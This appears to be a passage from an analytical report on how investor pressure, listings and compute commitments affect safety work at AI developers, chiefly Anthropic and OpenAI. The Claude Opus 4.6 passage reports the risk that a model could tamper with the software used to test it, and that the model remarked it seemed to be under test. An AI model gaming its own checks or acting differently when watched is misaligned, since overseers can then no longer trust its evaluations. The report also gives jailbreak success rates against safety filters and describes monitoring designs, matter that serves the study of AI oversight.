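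OpenAI did not raise all the money at the new price either. It set a deadline at the end of October, and some investors reduced their planned investments. The company cut the round to at most $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo. A week later it had raised $11 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), and at the start of December the round was still incomplete.

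Private investors can refuse a price, and OpenAI had to respond within weeks when they did. The discipline was mild, though, because the $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47 percent higher than in March. Some of the pressure also came from the stock market. AI-linked shares fell sharply on the day of OpenAI's deadline, and private investors have little reason to pay a high price for a company when similar ones have just become cheaper.

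Public investors can also affect a private company through its listed shareholders. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent in June, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might not list until 2027, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

### OpenAI's postponed listing

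In an interview that Fortune published on 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that events around AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI developers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns.

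The dates don't fit the idea that Altman's statement was an excuse for weak demand. In mid-September investors were offering $1.2 trillion, more than the $1 trillion that Altman had reportedly been holding out for in June. The reports of weak demand came in October.

The dates do not support safety as the main reason either. OpenAI was already considering a 2027 listing in June, reportedly to get a higher price. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By the time Altman cited safety, the company had mostly decided to wait. Safety may have strengthened the case for a delay. OpenAI had also said in June that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company.

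A company that postpones its IPO can still release models as planned. Altman said there was still work to do on safety and alignment, but in the remarks Fortune quoted, he didn't promise to delay a release.

In September, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that new private money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. If investor demand is weak and the money falls short, OpenAI has less freedom to wait. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

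Sam Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited to run a public company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*). But he also said that OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would eventually exceed the limits on how many shareholders a private company can have.

### Conditions on the money

Investors can also make funding conditional on what a company does. In spring 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and its for-profit arm capped what investors could earn. SoftBank wanted it to become a more conventional company with ordinary shares.

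OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, two months before the deadline. The nonprofit kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion.

This is the clearest case of investors putting a dollar amount and a deadline on a change in an AI developer's structure. It doesn't prove that SoftBank caused the change, because OpenAI had already announced a plan to restructure in December 2024. SoftBank also didn't get everything it wanted. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but SoftBank still went ahead.

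According to the investment firm inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Anthropic in turn committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud computing.

A milestone can put more pressure on managers than a valuation does, because they know exactly how much they lose by missing it. Its effect on safety depends on what it measures, since a sales target encourages a quick release and a target for completed safety tests would encourage patience. For Anthropic, the condition soon mattered less, because a month later it raised more than three times the conditional amount from other investors.

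Amazon also has two reasons to want Anthropic to grow, because it owns shares in the company and sells it computing. The same is true of Google, and of Microsoft and Nvidia, which both bought shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's IPO. A supplier with expensive data centers to fill has less reason than a shareholder who cares only about the share price to accept a slower year in exchange for a lower risk of disaster.

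### Shares held by staff

AI developers pay employees partly in shares. These are hard to sell while the company is private, so developers arrange sales in which chosen investors buy from staff at an agreed price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

These sales give employees a personal interest in the company's valuation. Anthropic's lead investors paid $259.14 a share in February 2026 and $589.01 in May. An employee with 10,000 shares became $3.3 million richer on paper in about three months. A company whose valuation stops rising may also lose researchers to a rival whose shares they still expect to make gains like these.

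Selling shares could have the opposite effect, since someone who already has a few million dollars in cash can afford to object or resign. Both effects are plausible, and the size of the sales doesn't show which is stronger.

Trading among outsiders can also produce a share price between funding rounds. In the weeks before Anthropic's May round, buyers on unofficial markets paid prices that implied a valuation of about $1 trillion, and the company publicly warned investors against some of the platforms. By then Anthropic was still private but had something close to a continuous share price, although it was less reliable than Boeing's.

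### Compute contracts that assume growth

Developers have to reserve data-center capacity years before they know how many customers will need it. Anthropic has committed large sums to this, but press reports disagree about the total. Its October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left that figure blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Tully counted seven contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) separated cloud services from leased chips, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reached another total.

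Anthropic gave its own total on 2 November. It covers purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after the end of September, and substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, singles out the minimum that Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers. A further amendment on 10 November raised the overall total slightly, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

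| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | Sean |
| $441 billion | The part of seven infrastructure contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases in the October filing | Kahn |
| $630 billion | All seven infrastructure contracts | Tully |
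| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the 10 November filing | EconoTimes |

Tully's figures mean that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the seven contracts by value. That share may not hold for the full $900.9 billion, which includes other agreements. If none of the seven contracts has changed, at least $441 billion of that total, or about half, is fixed.

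Even Anthropic's fixed commitments to cloud companies differ from debt, because it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Other contracts are less binding. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, which could total $45 billion, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice.

The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It has committed to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that first year. The most demanding period is from late 2027 to the end of 2030, when payments will average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue. The remaining $449 billion is spread over 2031 to 2045, at about $30 billion a year.

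Anthropic also concludes in its filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments. But the growth it needs in the first year is well below its recent rate. The research company Sacra notes that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute. To keep that ratio while paying $70.7 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion over the twelve months. That would require growth of roughly 25 percent a quarter, compared with 47 percent in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because payments due don't exactly match the compute expenses in the accounts.

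Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning he sees about a one in ten chance that growth will be slower. Anthropic has signed many contracts since then. If it has kept to this rule, its contracts leave some room for a slow year.

Anthropic's customers have made few long-term commitments. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Boeing had thousands of firm orders for the MAX, so it could have slowed production temporarily and still had years of work. Anthropic's obligations last longer than its sales contracts, which makes it more vulnerable if a rival releases a better model first.

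How much this affects a single release is less clear. Two weeks of next year's compute will cost about $2.7 billion whether or not a new model is ready, but customers will be using existing models on much of that capacity. Under these contracts, a long period of slow growth is dangerous, but a short delay isn't necessarily.

OpenAI has the same problem with less certain funding. It told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Its revenue was about $2 billion a month in early 2026, and it internally projected a loss of around $14 billion for the year. The $122 billion it raised in March should cover losses of that size for some time, but it won't cover the compute target.

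### What the listing changed for Anthropic

Anthropic confidentially sent a draft of its S-1 to the SEC on 1 June, four days after announcing its last private round (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent higher, and had fallen to about $107 by midday (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

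Anthropic and its bankers had spent weeks asking large investors what they would pay, yet the price still jumped by a third overnight, which suggests how imprecise negotiated prices are. From then on, Anthropic's managers could not choose who priced the company or when.

Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts for it to meet. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how the founders and an independent trust control most of the important votes, which leaves public shareholders little power to replace its managers. Investor pressure must therefore come mainly through the share price, which affects the wealth of everyone who works there.

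In the United States, people who buy shares in an IPO can also sue the company over an important false statement or omission in its registration document, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For later statements, shareholders generally have to prove that managers misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

A listed developer has a strong reason to disclose risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the discussion of risks takes up about 30 percent of the document. In its 2 November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to apply as its models become more capable. Anyone worried about AI systems speeding up AI research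 would want to know this, and Anthropic published it in a document meant for investors.

The same law can also discourage openness. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to check what its researchers say. Chakravorti mainly objects that the filing covers harms to others only where they could become costs for Anthropic.

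Boeing's record on disclosure is discouraging. It had been a listed company for decades when it built the MAX, but its shareholders didn't learn about MCAS until after the first crash. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that after the crashes it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Investors may also read a warning about a company and buy its shares anyway. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic sold the shares above the planned range that evening, and they rose the next morning. One day's trading has many causes, but there is no sign that the statement hurt Anthropic.

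In return, the listing made Anthropic much less dependent on the next funding round. It had $122 billion of cash and short-term investments before the IPO, and the share sales added $107 billion. The total is more than three times what it owes for compute and other commitments in the first twelve months. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still seeking up to $9 billion to complete its funding round.

The best argument that a listing could help safety is that Anthropic could then hold back a model for several months and disappoint its shareholders without running short of cash. A private company that is about to raise money has less freedom to do this, because a bad quarter could hurt its fundraising. The benefit would be temporary, since the cash from the listing covers only about half of what Anthropic has committed through 2030, and a low share price would then make it expensive to raise more.

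### Two studies of listed companies

The best-known evidence that a listing distorts decisions comes from finance chiefs. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even if it meant a small loss of value. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth.

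Safety testing can easily count as discretionary spending, so the survey supports the usual account of Boeing. That account fits Anthropic less well so far. In the last full quarter before its IPO, Anthropic let spending on short-term compute and matched donations push it into an operating loss. A company determined to smooth its earnings would have tried to avoid at least one of these expenses. The donation charge may have seemed harmless, though, because the adjusted profit figures exclude it.

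Executives at a growth company might treat revenue targets the way those in the survey treated earnings targets. If so, they would be tempted to move a release up into the current quarter rather than cut a budget. The survey didn't ask about this, but one could test it by checking whether listed developers release more models in the last weeks of a quarter than private ones do.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when investment opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if managers were protecting the share price.

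The private companies in that study are a poor match for OpenAI. Most had a few owners, who often ran the business themselves and had no outside investors to impress. OpenAI has taken more than $180 billion from investors and publicly renegotiates its valuation with them. Its exposure to investor pressure is already more like that of the listed companies, so the study gives little reason to expect a large change when OpenAI lists.

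If the study's result applied to AI developers, a listed developer would build less computing capacity than a private one, and its models might improve more slowly. People who worry about Anthropic's listing usually expect the opposite. The study's data covered spending on physical assets and acquisitions but not research, which is a large part of what an AI developer does.

### Labs inside larger companies

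Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab don't have to raise money from investors. Their parent companies fund them, largely from advertising profits, and nobody can buy shares in either lab alone. They might therefore seem free to take their time.

Rivalry can create schedule pressure whether or not an AI company is publicly listed. In late 2025 Google put its Gemini 3 model into its search engine within a day, which it called its fastest such deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a "code red", an eight-week push to improve the company's models that postponed work on advertising and shopping. Google and Meta have run similar all-out efforts, which Meta calls "lockdowns". OpenAI was private, while Google and Meta were listed.

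Labs inside mature companies may also face more cost-cutting pressure than independent ones. Investors value Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, partly on the profits of their established businesses, as they did Boeing. In the last week of October 2026, investors were questioning whether spending on data centers and chips would pay off, and several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected. A parent's profits also don't always cover its AI spending. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

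| Developer | Main source of money | Who sets its price | Likely financial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Funding rounds | Selected investors, at each round | Show growth before the next round |
| Anthropic | Customers and cash from share sales | The stock market, daily | Meet quarterly growth forecasts, then margins |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | The parent's advertising profits | Nobody separately | Protect the parent's business and justify its spending |
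| xAI | SpaceX | Nobody separately | Support the growth that SpaceX's price assumes |

xAI is also part of a listed company, but it doesn't have a mature parent. Before SpaceX's listing in June 2026, press reports suggested a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue. Its shares then rose 19 percent on their first day. SpaceX's investors are therefore betting on growth at least as heavily as Anthropic's, and xAI can't rely on them to be patient with a slow year.

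SpaceX also makes money when Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, grows. Anthropic's computing contract would bring SpaceX $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. xAI cannot use the data centers that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, so SpaceX's managers have to decide whether shareholders gain more from xAI's models or from the rent.

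## Whether the pressure falls on safety budgets or on testing time

A developer could instead use its safety researchers' compute to train the next model, serve customers or, in SpaceX's case, earn rent from a competitor. Safety work also takes staff, money and time before a release. Boeing's managers cut test hours to save money and kept a countdown clock to save days. Whether an AI developer is more tempted to save money or time on safety work depends first on how much there is to cut.

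### How much developers spend on safety

No frontier AI developer publishes a safety budget. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch can't separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

One difficulty is that much safety work also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of models that make up facts. Fixing this makes a model safer and easier to sell, so companies already have a competitive reason to do it. Protection against rare catastrophes brings no such advantage, and Trout argues that developers neglect it. The evidence includes a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose the strongest answer when the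 examples in the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measures researchers' opinions about priorities, not company spending. Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, works for a company that insures AI.

Publication counts are a doubtful measure of how much AI research is about safety. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and asks companies to devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety and ethical use. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts the publications of individual developers but expresses doubt that the count measures what matters. Developers have good reason to publish their safety research and keep secret the methods that make their models better, so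 safety's share of their publications is probably larger than its share of their research.

Most figures for safety staff come from former employees and the press. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and about 16 remained. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in 2024 that their team had grown by 39 percent in the previous year and by 37 percent so far that year, but growth rates don't show what share of the lab works on safety.

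| Developer | Safety's share of spending | Safety staff | Safety's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | About 16 on long-term safety in August 2024, by a former employee's count | 20 percent promised in 2023, delivery never shown |
| Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Growth rates only | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
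| xAI | Not disclosed | Two or three people for most of 2025, by press reports | Not disclosed |

If a developer halved its safety spending tomorrow, its investors and the public would probably find out from someone who resigned.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for this work.

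The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had also never made clear to the team whether the promised compute would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the fourth.

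Altman replied publicly to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, OpenAI said the 20 percent had always covered safety work across the whole company. This reading makes the promise much easier to keep, because work on ordinary product safety counts toward it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the total.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of the company's total. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If the compute secured by mid-2023 was worth roughly one year's spending, 20 percent of it would be only 0.7 percent of the annual budget three years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that budget at about $50 billion for 2026,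 so the promised compute would cost about $370 million. OpenAI could have honored the pledge without slowing its model development much, which makes the reported refusals harder to explain by cost. In 2023 and early 2024, though, chips were scarce, and the same 20 percent was a large part of what the company had.

Later commitments have mostly been about outside research or procedures. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. Neither commitment reserves compute for OpenAI's own safety researchers.

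### Why a small budget can still be in the way

Critics of the Boeing comparison can argue that, although the figures are missing, safety spending may be too small to be worth cutting. If safety took 2 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses, a share chosen only for illustration, it would have cost $350 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.4 billion at an annual rate. In the earlier example of a growth company, saving this sum every year would raise the company's value by about 1.2 percent. Abolishing the safety team would gain shareholders very little, and they might lose much more if researchers left in protest or a model caused harm.

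This argument is convincing about money, but safety work also uses things that a company can't quickly buy more of, most obviously compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investment that year.

When compute is scarce, safety research costs more than the accounts show. By Tunguz's estimate, Anthropic's gross margin was 85 percent in the third quarter, so serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and each dollar of compute spent on them brought in nearly $7. If Anthropic were turning customers away for lack of capacity, lending $100 million of compute to safety researchers would lose it almost $700 million in sales. But the company can rent more compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter,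 which limits the loss to the higher price it pays.

Senior people's attention is also scarce. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and proposed a process called "temporal compression", in which reviewers keep their formal role as development speeds up but have time for little more than following the procedure. A study of public documents can't establish how often this happens. If it does happen, a company could raise its safety budget every year while its reviews got worse.

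The third scarce thing is time before a release, and Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate what that costs.

### The price of waiting 90 days

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask the finance chief, before approving any launch, what a 90-day delay would do to cash, forecasts and pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for a delay. Because 90 days is close to one quarter, most of the numbers come from the third quarter of 2026.

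Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in that quarter. Compute made up $9.9 billion of the expenses. About $3.1 billion more consisted of items that Anthropic excludes from its adjusted profit, mainly matched donations and employees' shares, which use little cash. That leaves about $4.5 billion for everything else.

Anthropic will spend more on compute in the next year. It owes $70.7 billion over twelve months, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter, which brings its cash costs in a typical quarter to about $22.2 billion. The company has roughly $229 billion in cash and short-term investments, counting the money from its share sales.

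| What happens to sales during a 90-day delay | Revenue | Cash shortfall | Share of cash in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at the third-quarter level | $17.0 billion | $5.2 billion | 2% |
| They fall by a quarter | $12.7 billion | $9.5 billion | 4% |
| They fall by 80 percent | $3.4 billion | $18.8 billion | 8% |
| They stop completely | None | $22.2 billion | 10% |

The first row is the most realistic because customers would keep using the existing models. Most of the shortfall in that row comes from the larger compute bill and would occur even without the delay. If revenue had instead grown by 25 percent, Anthropic would still have been about $1 billion short, so the delay accounts for only about $4 billion. The estimate leaves out compute rented at short notice, but adding $5 billion for it would not change the conclusion.

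Anthropic can therefore afford a 90-day delay many times over. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that at the end of June, even before its IPO, only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves. Unlike Boeing's managers, Anthropic's can't tell themselves that a three-month test is too expensive.

Frontier AI companies could lose growth. In the earlier example, falling a quarter behind cost shareholders up to $170 billion, more than thirty times the cash shortfall in the first row.

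According to Anthropic's filing, models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. This suggests that customers switch to new models quickly, and it shows how short a model's commercial life is. A late release would put less than 80 percent of sales at risk, because most customers who switched to a new Claude model had been paying for an older one, and many would have kept paying for it. If a model earns most of its money in six months and its successor arrives on schedule, delaying the model by 90 days removes half of the period in which it is the company's best product. If the successor is also 90 days late, the model gets its full six months, but the company runs three months behind its rivals throughout.

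Anthropic had to try something similar involuntarily in 2026. On 12 June, three days after it released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led it to suspend its two most capable models worldwide, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written while they were still unavailable. Revenue still rose 47 percent in the following quarter. Growth had slowed, but Anthropic's models had also been weak compared with its rivals' for a time, so the order's effect is impossible to isolate.

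A developer with less cash has less room to delay. OpenAI's annual compute budget was about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter, and its revenue of about $2 billion a month in early 2026 covered roughly half of that. OpenAI could also pay for a 90-day delay with the money it raised in March. But it was going to need more investors soon, and they would see a quarter without growth just before deciding how much the company was worth.

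### Tests that companies ran in a hurry

If growth pressure makes time scarce, we would expect to find cases of well-funded companies shortening their tests. There are several, and the best documented are at OpenAI.

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. Two months later, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet that date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model had passed. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the tests were rushed but sufficient, and that OpenAI was reconsidering how it ran them.

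In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model. They had had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and one of them said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the process also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

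OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published findings on o3 that month and warned that its testing time had been relatively short and its access limited.

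In its replies, OpenAI disputes that the tests were inadequate, but not that they had become shorter. Its defense has some force, because a company can run an automated test on a thousand machines at once and finish in an afternoon what took people weeks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among developers for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. More money would therefore relieve part of the pressure on testing, but it would not help with a danger that people notice only after using a model for two months, as happened with GPT-4.

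For other developers, there is less evidence about how long they tested their models and more about late safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It called the March version experimental and said it had already tested the model internally. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but it does mean outsiders couldn't check them before people started using the model.

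In the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its staff were short of time and had relied on the model itself to repair the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behavior, received access in late January, less than two weeks before the release. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

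The last case deserves more weight than the others because it doesn't depend on unnamed sources. The company had also just raised, or was about to finish raising, $30 billion, so a lack of money can't explain it. None of these cases shows that investors set the date. Trout reads the reports of rushed tests as signs of a race for market share, in which startups that miss their promised growth risk losing their backers, but rivalry alone could produce the same haste.

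### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

Shorter tests save days or weeks. A commitment to stop training could cost months, and Anthropic withdrew one in February 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that if capabilities got ahead of safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". It also reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes the later versions. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more general descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later.

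On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause. The company instead promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it called ambitious but not binding. It presented some of the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

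Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, an AI policy research center, largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and it thought an honest policy was better than one the company would not follow. It also worried that other developers, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, might retreat too.

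*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames growth pressure. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month, and the essay argues that the company could not keep both a promise to stop and a promise to grow into that valuation. It adds that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time the company weakened the policy. That is true but proves little, since the valuation rose throughout and any sequence of changes would fit the pattern. The essay's explanation is also hard to distinguish from Kaplan's, because a company that fears falling behind its rivals and a company that fears disappointing its investors would both give up the commitment that threatened to delay them most.

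The new policy probably costs Anthropic more than the old one, because the company has to write the reports and pay for the reviews. A company under Boeing's kind of cost pressure would have tried to save money there. Anthropic accepted the expense but dropped its obligation to wait.

OpenAI had also announced in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers had generally weakened important commitments. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in Anthropic's IPO filing. In his reading, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but slow down only if the whole industry did, and it understated how much it was willing to pay for safety.

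### Safeguards that cost money on every query

One part of safety spending, the safeguards on released models, does resemble the costs that Boeing cut. Developers run filters on users' queries and the model's answers, and they monitor for misuse. These safeguards use compute on every query, so their cost rises with sales and reduces the gross margin, which investors already examine closely.

In January 2025 Anthropic published measurements of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognize requests for help with, for example, chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 test prompts written to get around a model's safety training from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

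A year later the company reported a design that added only about 1 percent. A check that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation, and only suspicious conversations go on to a filter that uses more. Some safeguards in use cost more. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that filters against biological weapons came close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models and cut into its margins.

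The effect on the margin depends on how much of its revenue a company spends on serving customers. Tunguz estimates that Anthropic spent about 15 percent in the third quarter. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that earlier in the year the company had told investors to expect its gross margin to rise from about 50 percent to 77 percent by 2028. The table therefore also includes a company with a 50 percent margin.

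| Safeguards | Cost to Anthropic per quarter | Margin lost if gross margin is 85% | Margin lost if gross margin is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 percent to compute for serving customers | $25 million | 0.15 points | 0.5 points |
| Make up 5 percent of serving costs | $127 million | 0.75 points | 2.5 points |
| Add 23.7 percent to compute for serving customers | $487 million | 2.9 points | 9.6 points |

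The middle row would be closest to Anthropic's actual position if the 5 percent applied to all its models. Removing the filters would then raise its adjusted operating profit by about 5 percent. While revenue is growing by 47 percent a quarter, profit at a constant margin rises 5 percent in about twelve days, and no sensible manager would risk a scandal for that. If growth slowed to 10 percent a year, the same gain would take about six months. The filters would cost the same as before, but removing them would have become one of the easier ways to improve results.

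The saving is also worth more to shareholders than it first appears, because it grows with sales. In the growth formula, raising the later profit margin from 30 to 30.75 percent adds 2.5 percent to the company's value. In the Anthropic example that is about $43 billion, nearly as much as the $50 billion shareholders lose when growth starts a quarter late. A company that expects its investors to look beyond the next quarter therefore has some reason to spend less on safeguards even while it is growing fast.

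Falling prices would strengthen the temptation. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. When a developer charges less for the same work, the filters cost a larger share of the remaining revenue. One company's margins may also affect how investors value another, since PitchBook (2026) expected investors to use the gross margin that Anthropic disclosed as a benchmark for OpenAI.

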